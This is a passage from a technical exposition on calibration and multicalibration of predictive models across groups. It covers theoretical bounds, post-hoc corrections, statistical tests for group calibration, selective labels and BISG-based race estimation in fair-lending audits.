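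*Autocalibration and Tweedie-dominance for Insurance Pricing with Machine Learning* (2021) reports that the predictions of boosted trees and neural networks generally add up to well below the total of actual claims, even on their own training data. According to *One-Shot Individual Claims Reserving* (2026), linear regression keeps the balance property, but networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard step-by-step method, lose it. *From Chain-Ladder to Individual Claims Reserving* (2026) corrects this by multiplying all of a network's predictions by a single factor so that their average matches the observed one. This fixes the total but not necessarily the averages in smaller parts of the portfolio, as the 2021 paper warns.

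More training can't solve the problem of missing information about the group. In the coin population, the best prediction given the inputs is still 0.096 too low on average for members of G = 1.

A model can also meet the condition on its training data and then fail when the population changes. Suppose 80% of group A becomes high type. Its outcome rate rises to 0.52, so the model that predicts 0.4 for everyone in A is now 0.12 too low. The model that predicts the true chances still meets the condition, because its average prediction also rises to 0.52. If the chances themselves changed, both models would fail.

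### How close to optimal a model has to be

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, prove a bound for the stricter condition of conditional calibration. They measure a model's departure from it by

E| h(X) − E[Y | h(X), W] |,

the average distance between a prediction and the outcome rate among cases that share the prediction and the group. They compare the model's loss with that of E[Y | X, W], the best prediction given both the inputs and the group. If the model's squared error exceeds this benchmark by ε, the average distance is at most 4√ε. For a single group with share s, their bound is 2√(ε/s).

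For squared error, a shorter argument removes the factor of 4. The excess ε is the average squared distance between h(X) and E[Y | X, W]. Averaging over cases with the same prediction and group can't increase the average distance, and an average distance is never more than the square root of the average squared distance. So the departure from conditional calibration is at most √ε.

The benchmark uses the group even when the model can't. For squared error, Liu and colleagues split the excess into three parts:

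- the model's loss compared with the best model of its kind, which more data and better training reduce
- the loss of that best model compared with E[Y | X], which a more flexible kind of model reduces
- the cost of not knowing the group, E[Var(E[Y | X, W] | X)], which only better inputs reduce

In the coin population, the best prediction given the inputs has an excess loss of 0.3² × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0144, all of it from not knowing the group. The average distance is 0.096. The shorter argument gives an upper bound of 0.12, and the original bound is 0.48.

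Because these bounds take the square root of the excess, even the tighter one guarantees an average distance below 0.01 only if the excess is below 0.0001. Liu and colleagues show that no better guarantee is possible in general. They construct problems in which the excess shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of training cases n grows, but the calibration gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n under any learning algorithm. For a group with share s, the corresponding rate is 1/√(sn). A developer also cannot calculate a model's excess, because nobody knows the loss of E[Y | X, W].

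Liu and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging. They trained logistic regressions on two datasets, using 80% of each. One has 14 demographic features for 48,842 people and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The other has 7 features for 7,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and is used to predict whether they will reoffend within two years. On the income data, the model was close to calibrated for gender and race when it had those features. When they were withheld, its calibration was only slightly worse, and the 95% confidence intervals for the groups' outcome rates still overlapped in every tenth of the score range. The intervals also overlapped in most or all tenths for groups based on age, education, type of employer and hours worked, and for combinations of race and gender.

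Overlapping intervals are fairly weak evidence, since intervals are wide for groups with few cases. The trends are more convincing, and they are what the bound predicts. As the training set grew, which moves the loss closer to the benchmark, knowing the group added less to what could be learned about the outcome from the score. It added more with fewer features or a stronger penalty, which move the loss further from the benchmark.

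Liu and colleagues conclude that ordinary training favours group calibration over other fairness criteria. They add that people should be satisfied with calibration as a standard of fairness only if they are comfortable with unconstrained machine learning.

### Large neural networks

The bound applies only to models that are nearly optimal given the inputs and group, which few real models are. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) drop this requirement in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*. Their result covers models that are neural networks with n nodes, and every group that a network with k nodes can pick out. For all but at most (k + 2)/α values of n, every n-node network whose squared error is within ε of the best possible for its size is multicalibrated over those groups with tolerance √(α + ε).

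The proof uses the fact that if a network fails on some group, adding a correction of about k nodes for that group lowers its squared error by more than α + ε. So either the original network was not within ε of the best for its size, or the best achievable error falls by more than α when a network grows by about k nodes. The best achievable error starts at 1 or less and never goes below 0, so drops that large can occur at only a limited number of sizes.

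The guarantee is loose. For groups that 100 nodes can pick out and a tolerance of 0.01, α is 0.0001 and the guarantee allows up to 1,020,000 unlucky sizes. That tolerance also allows a gap of 0.1 in a group that makes up 10% of the population, and any gap at all in a group that makes up 1%. Adding a small penalty for each node removes the problem of unlucky sizes.

Training is also not guaranteed to find a nearly optimal network of a given size. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) calls the result "non-constructive" for this reason. Błasiok and colleagues warn against reading it as a promise that optimising a neural network automatically makes it fair. They also note that the claim is false for simpler kinds of model, since the logistic regression with the lowest expected loss is not always classically calibrated.

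### Correcting a finished model

When training leaves a gap, an analyst can correct the predictions afterwards. This takes cases with known outcomes and groups, and the group must also be available whenever the model makes a new prediction. Stronger corrections have more numbers to estimate. For 20 groups that don't overlap, the main options are:

| Correction | Numbers to estimate | What holds afterwards on the data used |
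|---|---|---|
| Shift each group's predictions | 20 | The mean condition |
| Fit a line in each group | 40 | Weak calibration |
| Average outcomes by group and ten prediction bands | 200 | Conditional calibration of the new predictions |

Shifting all of a group's predictions by the same amount can help a lot if the model is wrong only about each group's average level. Subtracting 0.15 from the type-average model's predictions in A and adding 0.15 in B turns them into the true chances. With 1,000 labelled cases in a group, a general bound in Roth's book guarantees with 95% confidence that the corrected average is within 0.086 of the group's true average. The usual margin of error for yes-or-no outcomes would be about 0.03.

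Shifting the swapped model's predictions doesn't help, but fitting a line in each group restores the true chances. However, slopes are harder to estimate than averages. With 100 cases from group A, the standard error is about 0.05 for the average and about 0.22 for the slope, and the slope's error is larger still if the predictions vary less. Both corrections can push predictions below 0 or above 1, and clipping them to that range makes the averages slightly wrong again.

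A straight-line correction can't fix a model that is too high in the middle of its range and too low at the ends. To fix that, the analyst has to recalibrate on the prediction and the group together. The simplest method is to divide each group into bands of similar predictions and replace every prediction in a band with the band's average outcome. With 10,000 cases in 200 bands, each average is based on about 50 cases and has a standard error of around 0.07. The method also erases any useful differences between predictions in the same band.

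*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) trains boosted decision trees to correct a model's errors, without fixed bands or a list of groups. Meta uses the method on hundreds of models. The trees receive both the features that define the groups and the model's own prediction, so they can find errors that occur only for certain people at certain scores. Correcting the predictions can create new errors at the new scores, so the method repeats the process with the corrected predictions as input. It stops when the loss on separate validation data no longer falls, and it leaves the original model unchanged if the first round doesn't help.

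In live tests at Meta, MCGrad did significantly better on 24 of 27 models than Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits a single logistic curve to the scores. Across more than 120 other models, it improved the log loss for 88.7% and the expected calibration error for 86.0%. These figures show that the correction rarely reduces accuracy, but they are measured over whole populations, so they give little information about the gaps in particular groups. Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* that the error on the training data shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds. Their experiments confirm that stopping early on held-out data is necessary.

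Early stopping can therefore cause group errors in the original training and prevent them in the correction. In both cases it limits how much noise the model fits. Its effect on group errors depends on whether the gaps between each group's average prediction and average outcome close before fitting stops.

Holding back labelled data for a correction leaves less for training. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites a benchmark in which, on some tasks, models with a simple overall calibration method ended up better multicalibrated than models trained on less data to allow for a dedicated correction. One such simple method is isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the scores.

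### Overlapping groups

When groups overlap, correcting one can spoil another. Roth gives a procedure that deals with this by always correcting the worst violation:

1. For each group, find its share s of the population and the gap d between its average outcome and its average prediction.
2. Pick the group with the largest value of s·d².
3. If that value is no more than a chosen tolerance α, stop.
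4. Otherwise, add d to the prediction of every member of the group and return to step 1.

Every correction lowers the squared error by s·d², which is more than α. The squared error starts at 1 or less and can't become negative, so the procedure stops after at most 1/α corrections. This is how it runs in the standard population, starting from 0.55 for everyone, with A, B, the low types and the high types as groups:

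| Group corrected | Shift | A, low | A, high | B, low | B, high | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.2475 |
| Low types | −0.2 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.2275 |
| B | +0.25 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1963 |
| Low types | −0.125 | 0.225 | 0.55 | 0.475 | 0.8 | 0.1884 |
| High types | +0.075 | 0.225 | 0.625 | 0.475 | 0.875 | 0.1856 |

The low types need a second correction because the shift for B raised half of their predictions. With α = 0.001, the procedure stops after these four corrections, far below the bound of 1,000. Every prediction is then within 0.025 of the true chance.

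Roth also points out that a single least-squares regression can replace the step-by-step procedure. Each correction adds a constant to the predictions for one group, so the final model is the original plus a fixed amount for each group a case belongs to. The regression finds the best amounts directly. On the data used to fit it, it meets the mean condition exactly in every group, and its squared error is no higher than the procedure's. For the mean condition alone, there is little reason to prefer the step-by-step version.

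Correcting a model for more groups takes more data, and the proven error bounds are loose. For 50 groups and 100,000 cases, with shifts whose sizes add up to at most 1, Roth's bound on the gap between squared error in the sample and in the population is about 0.32. That is larger than the squared error of any sensible model, so an analyst has to rely on checks with fresh data.

The step-by-step approach becomes useful for stronger conditions. Correcting predictions for combinations of a group and a prediction band leads to multicalibration, but it can lose useful distinctions, as in Fedorova and colleagues' example, where different inputs end up with the same prediction. Gopalan and colleagues show that with yes-or-no outcomes, the product condition takes fewer cases to meet than full multicalibration. When the outcome has many categories, the number of cases needed grows polynomially with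 the number of categories for the product condition, compared with exponentially for full multicalibration.

### Small groups

In a small group, most of the observed gap between the average outcome and the average prediction may be noise, and correcting all of it can make the predictions less accurate. Suppose the true gaps average zero across groups, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and individual outcomes vary around the predictions with a variance of 0.2. In a group of 20 cases, the observed gap then has a sampling variance of 0.2/20 = 0.01. Leaving the predictions unchanged adds an expected 0.05² = 0.0025 to the group's squared error. Shifting them by the full observed gap removes this error but adds 0.01, four times as much.

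Shrinkage is a compromise that applies only part of the shift. The best fraction for a group with n cases is

n / (n + k), where k = (variance of single outcomes) / (variance of the true gaps).

Here k is 0.2/0.0025 = 80, so the correction is a fifth of the observed gap for a group of 20, half for a group of 80, and 96% for a group of 2,000. In the group of 20, the expected addition to the squared error falls to 0.002, slightly less than with no correction.

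With shrinkage, the small groups no longer meet the mean condition exactly on the data used. This is reasonable, because an exact match for those groups would mostly fit noise. Actuaries have long used this kind of estimate, which they call credibility, and Wüthrich notes that one standard form, the homogeneous Bühlmann–Straub estimator, still gets the total for the whole portfolio right. Choosing k requires guessing or estimating how much the true gaps vary, which is difficult with only a few groups.

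### Accurate models with biased groups

A more accurate model can have larger group errors than a less accurate one. *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) shows this with simulated data. Each case has five continuous inputs and two binary inputs, labelled gender and ethnicity. The outcome is a number that depends on the continuous inputs, partly through nonlinear terms and interactions. Gender and ethnicity together define four groups, and the outcome shifts by 0, −0.7, 0.8 or 0.5 depending on the group. The noise also differs between groups. Ye and Li repeated the simulation 50 times for each setting.

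Ye and Li compared a linear regression with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The forest often had lower squared error because it could fit curved relationships, but it could still have larger average errors within groups. The linear regression had the group indicators among its inputs, so its equations forced each group's average prediction to match its average outcome on the training data, a constraint the random forest lacks. When Ye and Li removed gender and ethnicity from the inputs, the linear regression's group errors grew.

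They then applied multicalibration boosting, which repeatedly finds the worst pattern in the model's errors and corrects it. They varied whether the procedure treated the four groups separately, whether it divided predictions into one, two or four bands, and whether it searched for patterns using constants, linear functions or decision trees. The number of bands made little difference. Constants helped considerably when the procedure treated the groups separately, but they did not improve a linear regression that already included the group indicators. Decision trees usually gave the largest improvements, including in irregular groups that nobody had specified in advance.

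Correcting more groups and bands reduced the calibration errors but slightly raised the overall squared error, especially when it split the data into many small cells. As the derivation at the start of this section shows, a correction always lowers the squared error if the analyst knows the averages exactly. When the analyst has to estimate them, each additional cell also adds noise. At their best stopping points, ordinary boosting had a lower squared error than multicalibration boosting, which did better than no correction. Three-fold cross-validation, which rotates the data used for checking, was a reliable way to decide when to stop.

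These results come from one simulated design, so the effects could be much larger or smaller elsewhere. But no method noticeably reduced the group errors when neither the model nor the correction had access to gender and ethnicity, and that result is likely to be general. If the four groups are equally common and unrelated to the other inputs, the best model without those two inputs is 0.85 too high on average for the group with the lowest outcomes. No correction based on the remaining inputs can reduce that error without making the other groups' averages worse.

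## Testing the condition on labelled data

Both conditions for weak calibration concern averages, so an analyst with labelled data can test them with ordinary statistics. Each case needs a prediction, an outcome and a recorded group, and should not have been used to train or correct the model.

If a model is weakly calibrated, the residual Y − h(X) and the product h(X)(Y − h(X)) both have a true average of zero in each group. Their sample averages won't be exactly zero, so the analyst has to allow for chance. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer, 2022), a guide for Swiss actuaries, gives a general method. The analyst multiplies the residuals by a "test function" of the inputs, averages the results, and tests whether the true average could be zero. Testing weak calibration requires two test functions per group, the group indicator and the indicator times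 the prediction.

For a group of n cases, the steps are:

1. For each case, compute the residual r = Y − h(X) and the product h(X)·r.
2. Find the mean and standard deviation of each, and divide the standard deviations by √n to get standard errors.
3. Divide each mean by its standard error to get z₁ and z₂.
4. Find the correlation ρ between r and h(X)·r, and compute T = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

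This is a joint Wald test. If the model is weakly calibrated and the group is reasonably large, T exceeds 5.99 in about 5% of samples. The p-value, the probability of a T at least this large under weak calibration, is e^(−T/2). If every case in the group has the same prediction, z₁ alone is enough. The standard errors assume the cases are independent, so several loans to one borrower shouldn't count as separate cases.

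### A group of 400

Suppose a group has these results:

| Prediction | Cases | Cases with the outcome | Outcome rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 200 | 70 | 0.35 |
| 0.56 | 200 | 90 | 0.45 |
| Average: 0.46 | 400 | 160 | 0.40 |

The mean residual is −0.06. The residuals have a variance of 0.24, so the standard error is √(0.24/400), or about 0.0245, and z₁ is about −2.4. The product has a mean of −0.0326 and a standard error of 0.0117, so z₂ is −2.8. T is about 9.6, with a p-value of 0.008. If this were the only group, the analyst would reject both conditions.

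The two z scores contain largely the same information, since ρ is 0.98. Subtracting the group's average prediction from h(X) before multiplying removes this overlap without changing T. The second z score is then −2.0, which is weaker evidence that the model exaggerates the difference between the two halves of the group.

If the group is one of 20, the threshold should be higher. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests, which raises the threshold for a single z score from 1.96 to about 3.0 and the threshold for T to 12.0. The group no longer fails. With four times as many cases and the same rates, it would:

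| | 400 cases | 1,600 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the mean residual | 0.0245 | 0.0122 |
| z₁ | −2.4 | −4.9 |
| Significant alone | yes | yes |
| Significant as one of 20 groups | no | yes |
| 95% interval for the mean residual | −0.108 to −0.012 | −0.084 to −0.036 |
| Chance of detecting a true gap of 0.06 among 20 groups | 28% | 97% |

The last row shows that passing the test with 400 cases is only weak evidence of calibration. If the model's predictions for this group were 0.06 too high on average, the corrected test would miss the error almost three times out of four.

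### Testing many groups

Without a correction, a perfectly calibrated model tested on 20 separate groups at the 5% level fails at least one test 64% of the time. The Bonferroni correction keeps that probability at or below 5%, but it misses many real gaps between predictions and average outcomes.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values of the m groups, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most 0.05k/m, and flags the k groups with the smallest p-values. On average, at most 5% of the flags are false. The group of 400 has a p-value of 0.014 for its mean residual, so the procedure would flag it if at least five of the other 19 groups had p-values of 0.015 or less. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) prove that the procedure controls false flags for their own test in large samples when the groups don't overlap.

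For overlapping groups, *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) uses the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data to measure how much the estimates vary. The resulting confidence bounds hold for all groups at once. One version adjusts the margin to the size of the group, which gives useful bounds for many more groups but looser bounds for the largest.

These methods work only if the analyst counts every group considered. Even when a model is calibrated, the largest z score among 200 groups is typically about 2.9. An analyst who tested that group as if it were the only one considered would report a p-value below 0.01. To avoid this, the analyst can fix the list of groups in advance, or find suspicious groups in half of the data and test them in the other half. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) suggests checking calibration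 plots for prespecified subgroups, including ones based on variables that the model doesn't use.

### Judging the size of a gap

A z score depends on both the size of the gap and the number of cases. A gap of 0.006 in a group of 160,000 gives the same z score as a gap of 0.06 in a group of 1,600, but the smaller gap may not matter. Tax and colleagues therefore distinguish a calibration error from its ratio to the noise. As the data grow, the error settles at its true size, while the ratio for a miscalibrated model keeps growing. They summarise many groups by taking the largest ratio.

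Taking the largest raw gap instead would mostly pick out small groups. With ten groups of 20 cases each and a perfectly calibrated model, there is about an even chance that at least one group shows a gap of 0.2 or more. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) reports that estimates of multicalibration error are mainly noise unless they are adjusted for group size.

Tang and colleagues test whether a gap exceeds a tolerance set in advance. They choose the harmful direction beforehand and compute a lower confidence bound for the gap. Suppose overprediction is the concern and the tolerance is 0.03. With ordinary standard errors, the 95% lower bound in the example is 0.020 for 400 cases and 0.040 for 1,600. The smaller sample shows that the model predicts too high, but only the larger one shows that the gap exceeds the tolerance. (Tang and colleagues use a method called empirical likelihood, which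 doesn't require a separate estimate of the variance.)

They also offer more sensitive tests for early warnings, where missing a problem is worse than a false alarm. With their settings, the most sensitive test raises an alarm in about 12.6% of large samples when the gap equals the tolerance, compared with 5% for the stricter test. An alarm is a reason to collect more data, but it doesn't prove a violation.

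Passing any of these tests means only that the analyst detected no violation in these groups at this sample size. As Fissler and colleagues note, failing to reject a hypothesis doesn't establish it. To show that a gap is smaller than 0.03, the analyst needs a confidence interval that lies entirely within 0.03 of zero. That takes about 1,025 cases even if the observed gap is exactly zero.

Groups defined by combinations of attributes soon become too small for this test. Splitting the group of 400 into eight equal parts leaves 50 cases in each, with a margin of error of 0.14. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) recommends reporting confidence intervals for such groups, which show the uncertainty.

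### Errors that the test can miss

Testing on the training data can hide errors. Fissler and colleagues modelled the cost of 82,017 workers' compensation claims. Their Poisson regression had an average error of exactly zero on the training data, overall and for each gender, with an overall p-value of 1. The equations used to fit the model guarantee this result, so it is not evidence that the model is good. On separate test data, the model's predictions were too high by an average of 125 per claim, which could be due to chance. Predictions from boosted trees were too low by an average of 2,044 per claim on the test data, with a p-value of about 0.00000001.

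Errors can also cancel within a group. The swapped model's mean residual in the standard population is zero, but with 400 cases from group A, the z score for the product would be about −6.6. Some errors go undetected even when the product is tested. The model that predicts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 where the true rates are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9 meets both conditions exactly, so it passes at any sample size. Testing each prediction separately would reveal the problem. In a group of 400, about 133 cases would have a prediction of 0.5, and their z score would be about −5.

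A model that predicts the group mean for everyone passes even that test, unless the analyst splits the group by type.

### Outcomes recorded only for selected cases

A lender only learns whether an applicant repays if it approves the loan. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that equal results for two groups among accepted applicants don't guarantee equal results among all applicants.

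Tests of calibration have the same problem. Suppose the outcome is default and a lender approves only the low types in group A. The model predicts 0.2 for low types and 0.9 for high types. Both conditions hold among approved loans. Among all applicants in group A, the average prediction is 0.55, but the default rate would be 0.4 if the lender approved them all.

Selection can also make a calibrated model fail the test. Suppose a model correctly predicts a default rate of 0.4 for a group of 100 applicants, and a loan officer approves the 50 who seem safest, whose true default rate is 0.3. On the approved loans, the model's predictions look 0.1 too high.

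Valdrighi and colleagues consider filling in the missing outcomes with a second model's predictions. This shifts a group's estimated outcome rate by the share of the group that was rejected, multiplied by the second model's average error on those applicants. If the lender rejects half the group and that error is 0.1, the shift is 0.05, almost as large as the gap in the worked example. Using the tested model to fill in the outcomes would be worse, because the residuals of rejected applicants would then automatically average zero.

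Another remedy is to weight the accepted cases. If the lender accepts one in ten applicants of a certain kind, each accepted one counts ten times. Weighting works only if every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance and the decision depends only on recorded information. The first example fails the first requirement, and decisions based on the loan officer's impressions fail the second. Valdrighi and colleagues pool acceptances under all earlier policies, which helps if an earlier policy accepted people the current one rejects. Approving a small random sample of applicants would meet both requirements, but some of those loans would not be repaid.

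### Grouping variables with many values

Age and income have too many values to test each one separately, so they are usually divided into bands, with the cut points fixed in advance. Another option is to use the variable itself as a test function, averaging (Y − h(X)) × age. This detects errors that rise or fall steadily with age, but it can miss a model whose predictions are too low for the youngest and oldest drivers and too high for everyone in between. Fissler and colleagues point out that accident risk often follows a bathtub shape, higher for the youngest and oldest drivers, so these errors are likely when a model assumes a steady trend. Bands or a smoothed plot of residuals against age would show them.

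For a variable such as postcode, the analyst can add up the squared z scores of each postcode's mean residual. With 1,000 postcodes of at least moderate size, the sum should be about 1,000 if the mean condition holds, with a standard deviation of about 45. A sum of 1,200 would be strong evidence that the model is wrong in some postcodes, but it wouldn't show which ones.

*Is this model reliable for everyone?* (2023) tests whether any poorly calibrated subgroup exists without trying to identify one, which is more feasible with limited data. The result can help an analyst decide whether a fuller search is worthwhile.

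### Searching for violations with boosted trees

A fixed list of test functions may miss the groups where a model fails, and lengthening the list reduces the power to detect any one failure. Gatti instead learns a single test function from the data, using three separate sets of cases:

1. The learning set trains the model.
2. The boosting set, together with the learning set, trains boosted decision trees as a benchmark.
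3. The test set supplies fresh residuals. Each one is multiplied by 1 where the benchmark's prediction is higher than the model's, and by −1 where it is lower.

Gatti rejects the model if the average signed residual is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If h(X) equals E[Y | X], the residuals average zero whatever the signs are, because the signs don't depend on the test outcomes. A poor benchmark therefore makes the test miss errors but doesn't cause extra false alarms.

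The signs stop errors from cancelling. For the model that predicts the group mean in the standard population, a good benchmark assigns −1 to low types and 1 to high types. The average signed residual is then 0.2 even though the model is weakly calibrated over A and B, so the test is too strict for someone who only needs weak calibration. The signs should depend only on the prediction and the group when testing conditional calibration, and only on the group when testing the mean condition.

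Gatti tried the method on a synthetic portfolio of 500,000 Swiss car insurance policies whose true claim rates are known. He put 60% of the policies in the learning set and 20% in each of the other two sets, and simulated new claims 100 times. A second version of the test, in which the signs depend only on the model's prediction, checks classical calibration.

| Model | Rejections of h(X) = E[Y given X] | Rejections of classical calibration |
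|---|---|---|
| True claim rates | 2 | 1 |
| Same prediction for everyone | 100 | 4 |
| Generalised linear model | 100 | 100 |
| The same, after isotonic regression | 100 | 46 |
| Overfitted boosted trees, after isotonic regression | 100 | 100 |

Isotonic regression makes a model classically calibrated on the learning set, but the overfitted trees did not stay calibrated on new data. An older test of whether h(X) equals E[Y | X] rejected the generalised linear model only once in 100 datasets.

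These results are impressive, but they came from a test set of 100,000 policies. When Gatti halved the test set and enlarged the learning set, the number of rejections of classical calibration for a well-tuned boosted model fell from 100 to 80. He doesn't claim that the method is always more powerful than competing methods.

Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, search for violations by predicting the model's errors. A prediction of h for a yes-or-no outcome implies an expected squared error of h(1 − h). If a second model can predict the actual squared error better than this, the first model isn't multicalibrated. The reason is that

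(Y − h)² − h(1 − h) = (1 − 2h)(Y − h),

so anything that helps to predict the left side also helps to predict the residual. The method has a blind spot at h = 1/2, where the squared error is always 1/4. Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several loss functions with different blind spots. In their experiments, the second model had a larger advantage in subgroups with larger calibration errors.

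No search is guaranteed to take little computation when the collection of groups is very rich. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that estimating a given model's multicalibration error can take more computation than training a multicalibrated model.

### Ranking models with a kernel measure

With enough data, nearly every real model fails a strict test of calibration. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (Moskvichev and Sejdinovic, 2025) therefore proposes a measure for ranking models, the conditional kernel calibration error. It is the squared distance between two rules, one giving the distribution of real outcomes for each prediction and the other giving the distribution of outcomes simulated from that prediction. The error is zero for a classically calibrated model. The method estimates both rules with a kernel, a formula for how similar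 two predictions are, so it doesn't need to divide predictions into bands.

Unlike the expected calibration error, the new measure depends little on how often the model makes each prediction. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts 0.3 for some cases and 0.6 for the rest, while the true rate is always 0.5. The expected calibration error ranges from 0.1 to 0.2, depending on how often the model predicts 0.3. With the simplest kernel, which treats different predictions as unrelated, the new measure is 0.1 for every mix of the two predictions.

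Moskvichev and Sejdinovic compared three neural networks and a constant prediction on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They first ranked the four models using all 10,000 test images, then drew 1,000 random samples of 500. The new measure reproduced the full ranking in 700 samples, while an earlier kernel measure did so in just over half. They also changed the brightness of 1,000 images from the larger ImageNet collection by up to 50% in either direction. The new measure consistently ranked the same one of two networks higher, while the earlier measure's ranking changed with the brightness. This test is less convincing because changing the brightness could also change how well calibrated a network is.

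The constant prediction ranked first on CIFAR-10, even though it was right only 10% of the time. The measure's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on how often each prediction occurs, but this is a drawback for anyone who needs group averages, because a group's average error does depend on that frequency. Adding the group to the kernel gives a measure of conditional calibration, but the experiments compared models only over whole populations.

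### When weak labels are enough

Sometimes an analyst has only partial information about outcomes. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, show how to test calibration with several kinds of incomplete labels. One kind consists of a sample of known yes cases and a separate sample of cases without labels. If π is the share of yes cases in the population, then for any test function t,

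E[t(X)(Y − h(X))] = π·E[t(X) | Y = 1] − E[t(X)h(X)].

The first term on the right needs only yes cases, and the second needs no outcomes. The formula tests the mean condition when t is a group indicator, and the product condition when t is the indicator times the prediction.

In the standard population, π is 0.55 and group A contains 36.4% of the yes cases, so the first term for A is 0.2. For a model that returns the true chances, the second term is half of 0.4, which is also 0.2, so the model passes. But if the analyst believes π is 0.6, the same model appears to be 0.036 too low in A and 0.064 too low in B. The known yes cases must also be representative. If doctors confirm a disease mainly in severe cases, the formula can give the wrong answer even when π is correct.

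Two unlabelled samples can be enough for this test if their shares of yes cases are known and different. Suppose yes cases make up 80% of the first sample and 30% of the second, while a group makes up 40% of the first and 30% of the second. If the yes cases are alike in both samples, and so are the no cases, the group must contain 44% of the yes cases and 24% of the no cases. The closer the two shares of yes cases are, the more the calculation magnifies sampling error.

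The third kind of data contains only yes cases, each recorded with r, the probability of a yes given its inputs. The formula divides the prediction by r, so a small error in a low r has a large effect. Recording r as 0.02 instead of 0.04 doubles the ratio for that case.

Futami and Ishida compared these estimates with estimates from full labels, using six types of model and four datasets on subjects such as income and credit default. The first two methods mostly gave results close to those from full labels. The third deviated in several cases, probably because the probabilities it uses came from another fitted model. All three methods apply only to yes-or-no outcomes and require π, which an analyst may have to estimate from a survey or another outside source.

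## Working with groups that were never recorded

In fair-lending audits, US regulators estimate a borrower's unrecorded race using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For each racial group, BISG uses the borrower's surname and address to compute a membership score p. As before, G is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else.

Even with accurate scores, the common ways of combining them with outcomes can give a badly wrong estimate of a group's average outcome.

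### Estimating race from a surname and an address

BISG applies Bayes' rule to census tables, as McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) explain in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*. For each race, it multiplies the race's share of the population, the share of people of that race who have the surname, and the share who live in the area. It then divides each product by the sum of them all to get probabilities that add up to 1.

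Suppose a fifth of a population belongs to a group, so the odds of membership are 1 to 4. A certain surname is three times as common among members as among non-members, and members are four times as likely as non-members to live in a certain neighbourhood. For someone with that surname in that neighbourhood, the odds are 1/4 × 3 × 4 = 3, which gives a score of 0.75. The surname alone would give 0.43.

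Multiplying the shares is valid only if surname and location are unrelated among people of the same race. Greengard and Gelman (2023), in *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, give reasons the two may be related. Relatives often live near each other, surnames can correlate with wealth, and ethnic groups within one census category, such as Indians and Chinese, have different surnames and live in different places. McCartan and colleagues note that BISG scores are nevertheless fairly well calibrated in practice.

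### What the scores have to satisfy

Kurbucz asks whether borrowers of different races have different outcomes when their credit characteristics are the same. These characteristics are the audit's controls. In this section, X stands for the controls instead of a model's inputs, and h stands for a model's prediction. The scores have to satisfy

E[G | p, X] = p.

This is conditional calibration with membership as the outcome, the score as the prediction, and the controls as the grouping variable. Among borrowers with a score of 0.7 and the same controls, 70% must be members.

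A correct probability built from richer information than the controls always satisfies the condition. Let Z be all the information behind the score, including the controls, and let p = E[G | Z]. Since Z determines both p and X, the tower property gives

E[G | p, X] = E[ E[G | Z] | p, X ] = E[ p | p, X ] = p.

An area's membership rate usually fails as a score for its individual residents. Suppose 30% of an area's residents belong to the group, and the analyst gives every resident a score of 0.3. If 50% of low-income residents are members but only 10% of high-income residents are, an analysis that controls for income will use a score that is too low for low-income residents and too high for high-income ones.

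BISG can fail for the same reason. A surname and an address don't determine someone's income or credit history, although Kurbucz describes BISG's information as strictly richer than the controls. Two borrowers with the same surname and address get the same score even if one earns far more than the other. The condition fails unless income is unrelated to race among such borrowers.

One remedy is to include the controls when computing the score, which requires data on how the controls vary by race. Another is to find a sample with self-reported race, such as the mortgage data that US lenders collect under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, and regress G − p on the score and the controls. If the condition holds, neither should predict the difference. If it fails, the analyst can use the sample to recalibrate the scores.

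### Three estimates of the same gap

In the coin population, the outcome rate is 0.7 for members and 0.4 for everyone else, a gap of 0.3. At the two equally common scores, 0.2 and 0.8, it is 0.46 and 0.64. An analyst who sees only scores and outcomes could estimate the gap in three ways:

| Method | Calculation | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting outcomes by the score | 0.604 − 0.496 | 0.108 |
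| Thresholding the score at 0.5 | 0.64 − 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Covariance of score and outcome, divided by the score's variance | 0.027 / 0.09 | 0.3 |

Weighting counts someone with a score of 0.8 as 0.8 of a member and 0.2 of a non-member. Thresholding counts the same person as a member, even though a fifth of people with that score are not members. Both methods mix the two groups, which shrinks the measured gap between them.

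The third method, which Kurbucz calls the moment estimator, corrects for the mixing. Between scores of 0.2 and 0.8, the share of members rises by 0.6 and the outcome rate by 0.18. If the outcome rate keeps rising at the same pace as the share of members goes from 0 to 1, it rises by 0.18/0.6 = 0.3 in total.

The error from weighting has a simple formula. Under the condition on the scores, E[p] equals E[G], so for members

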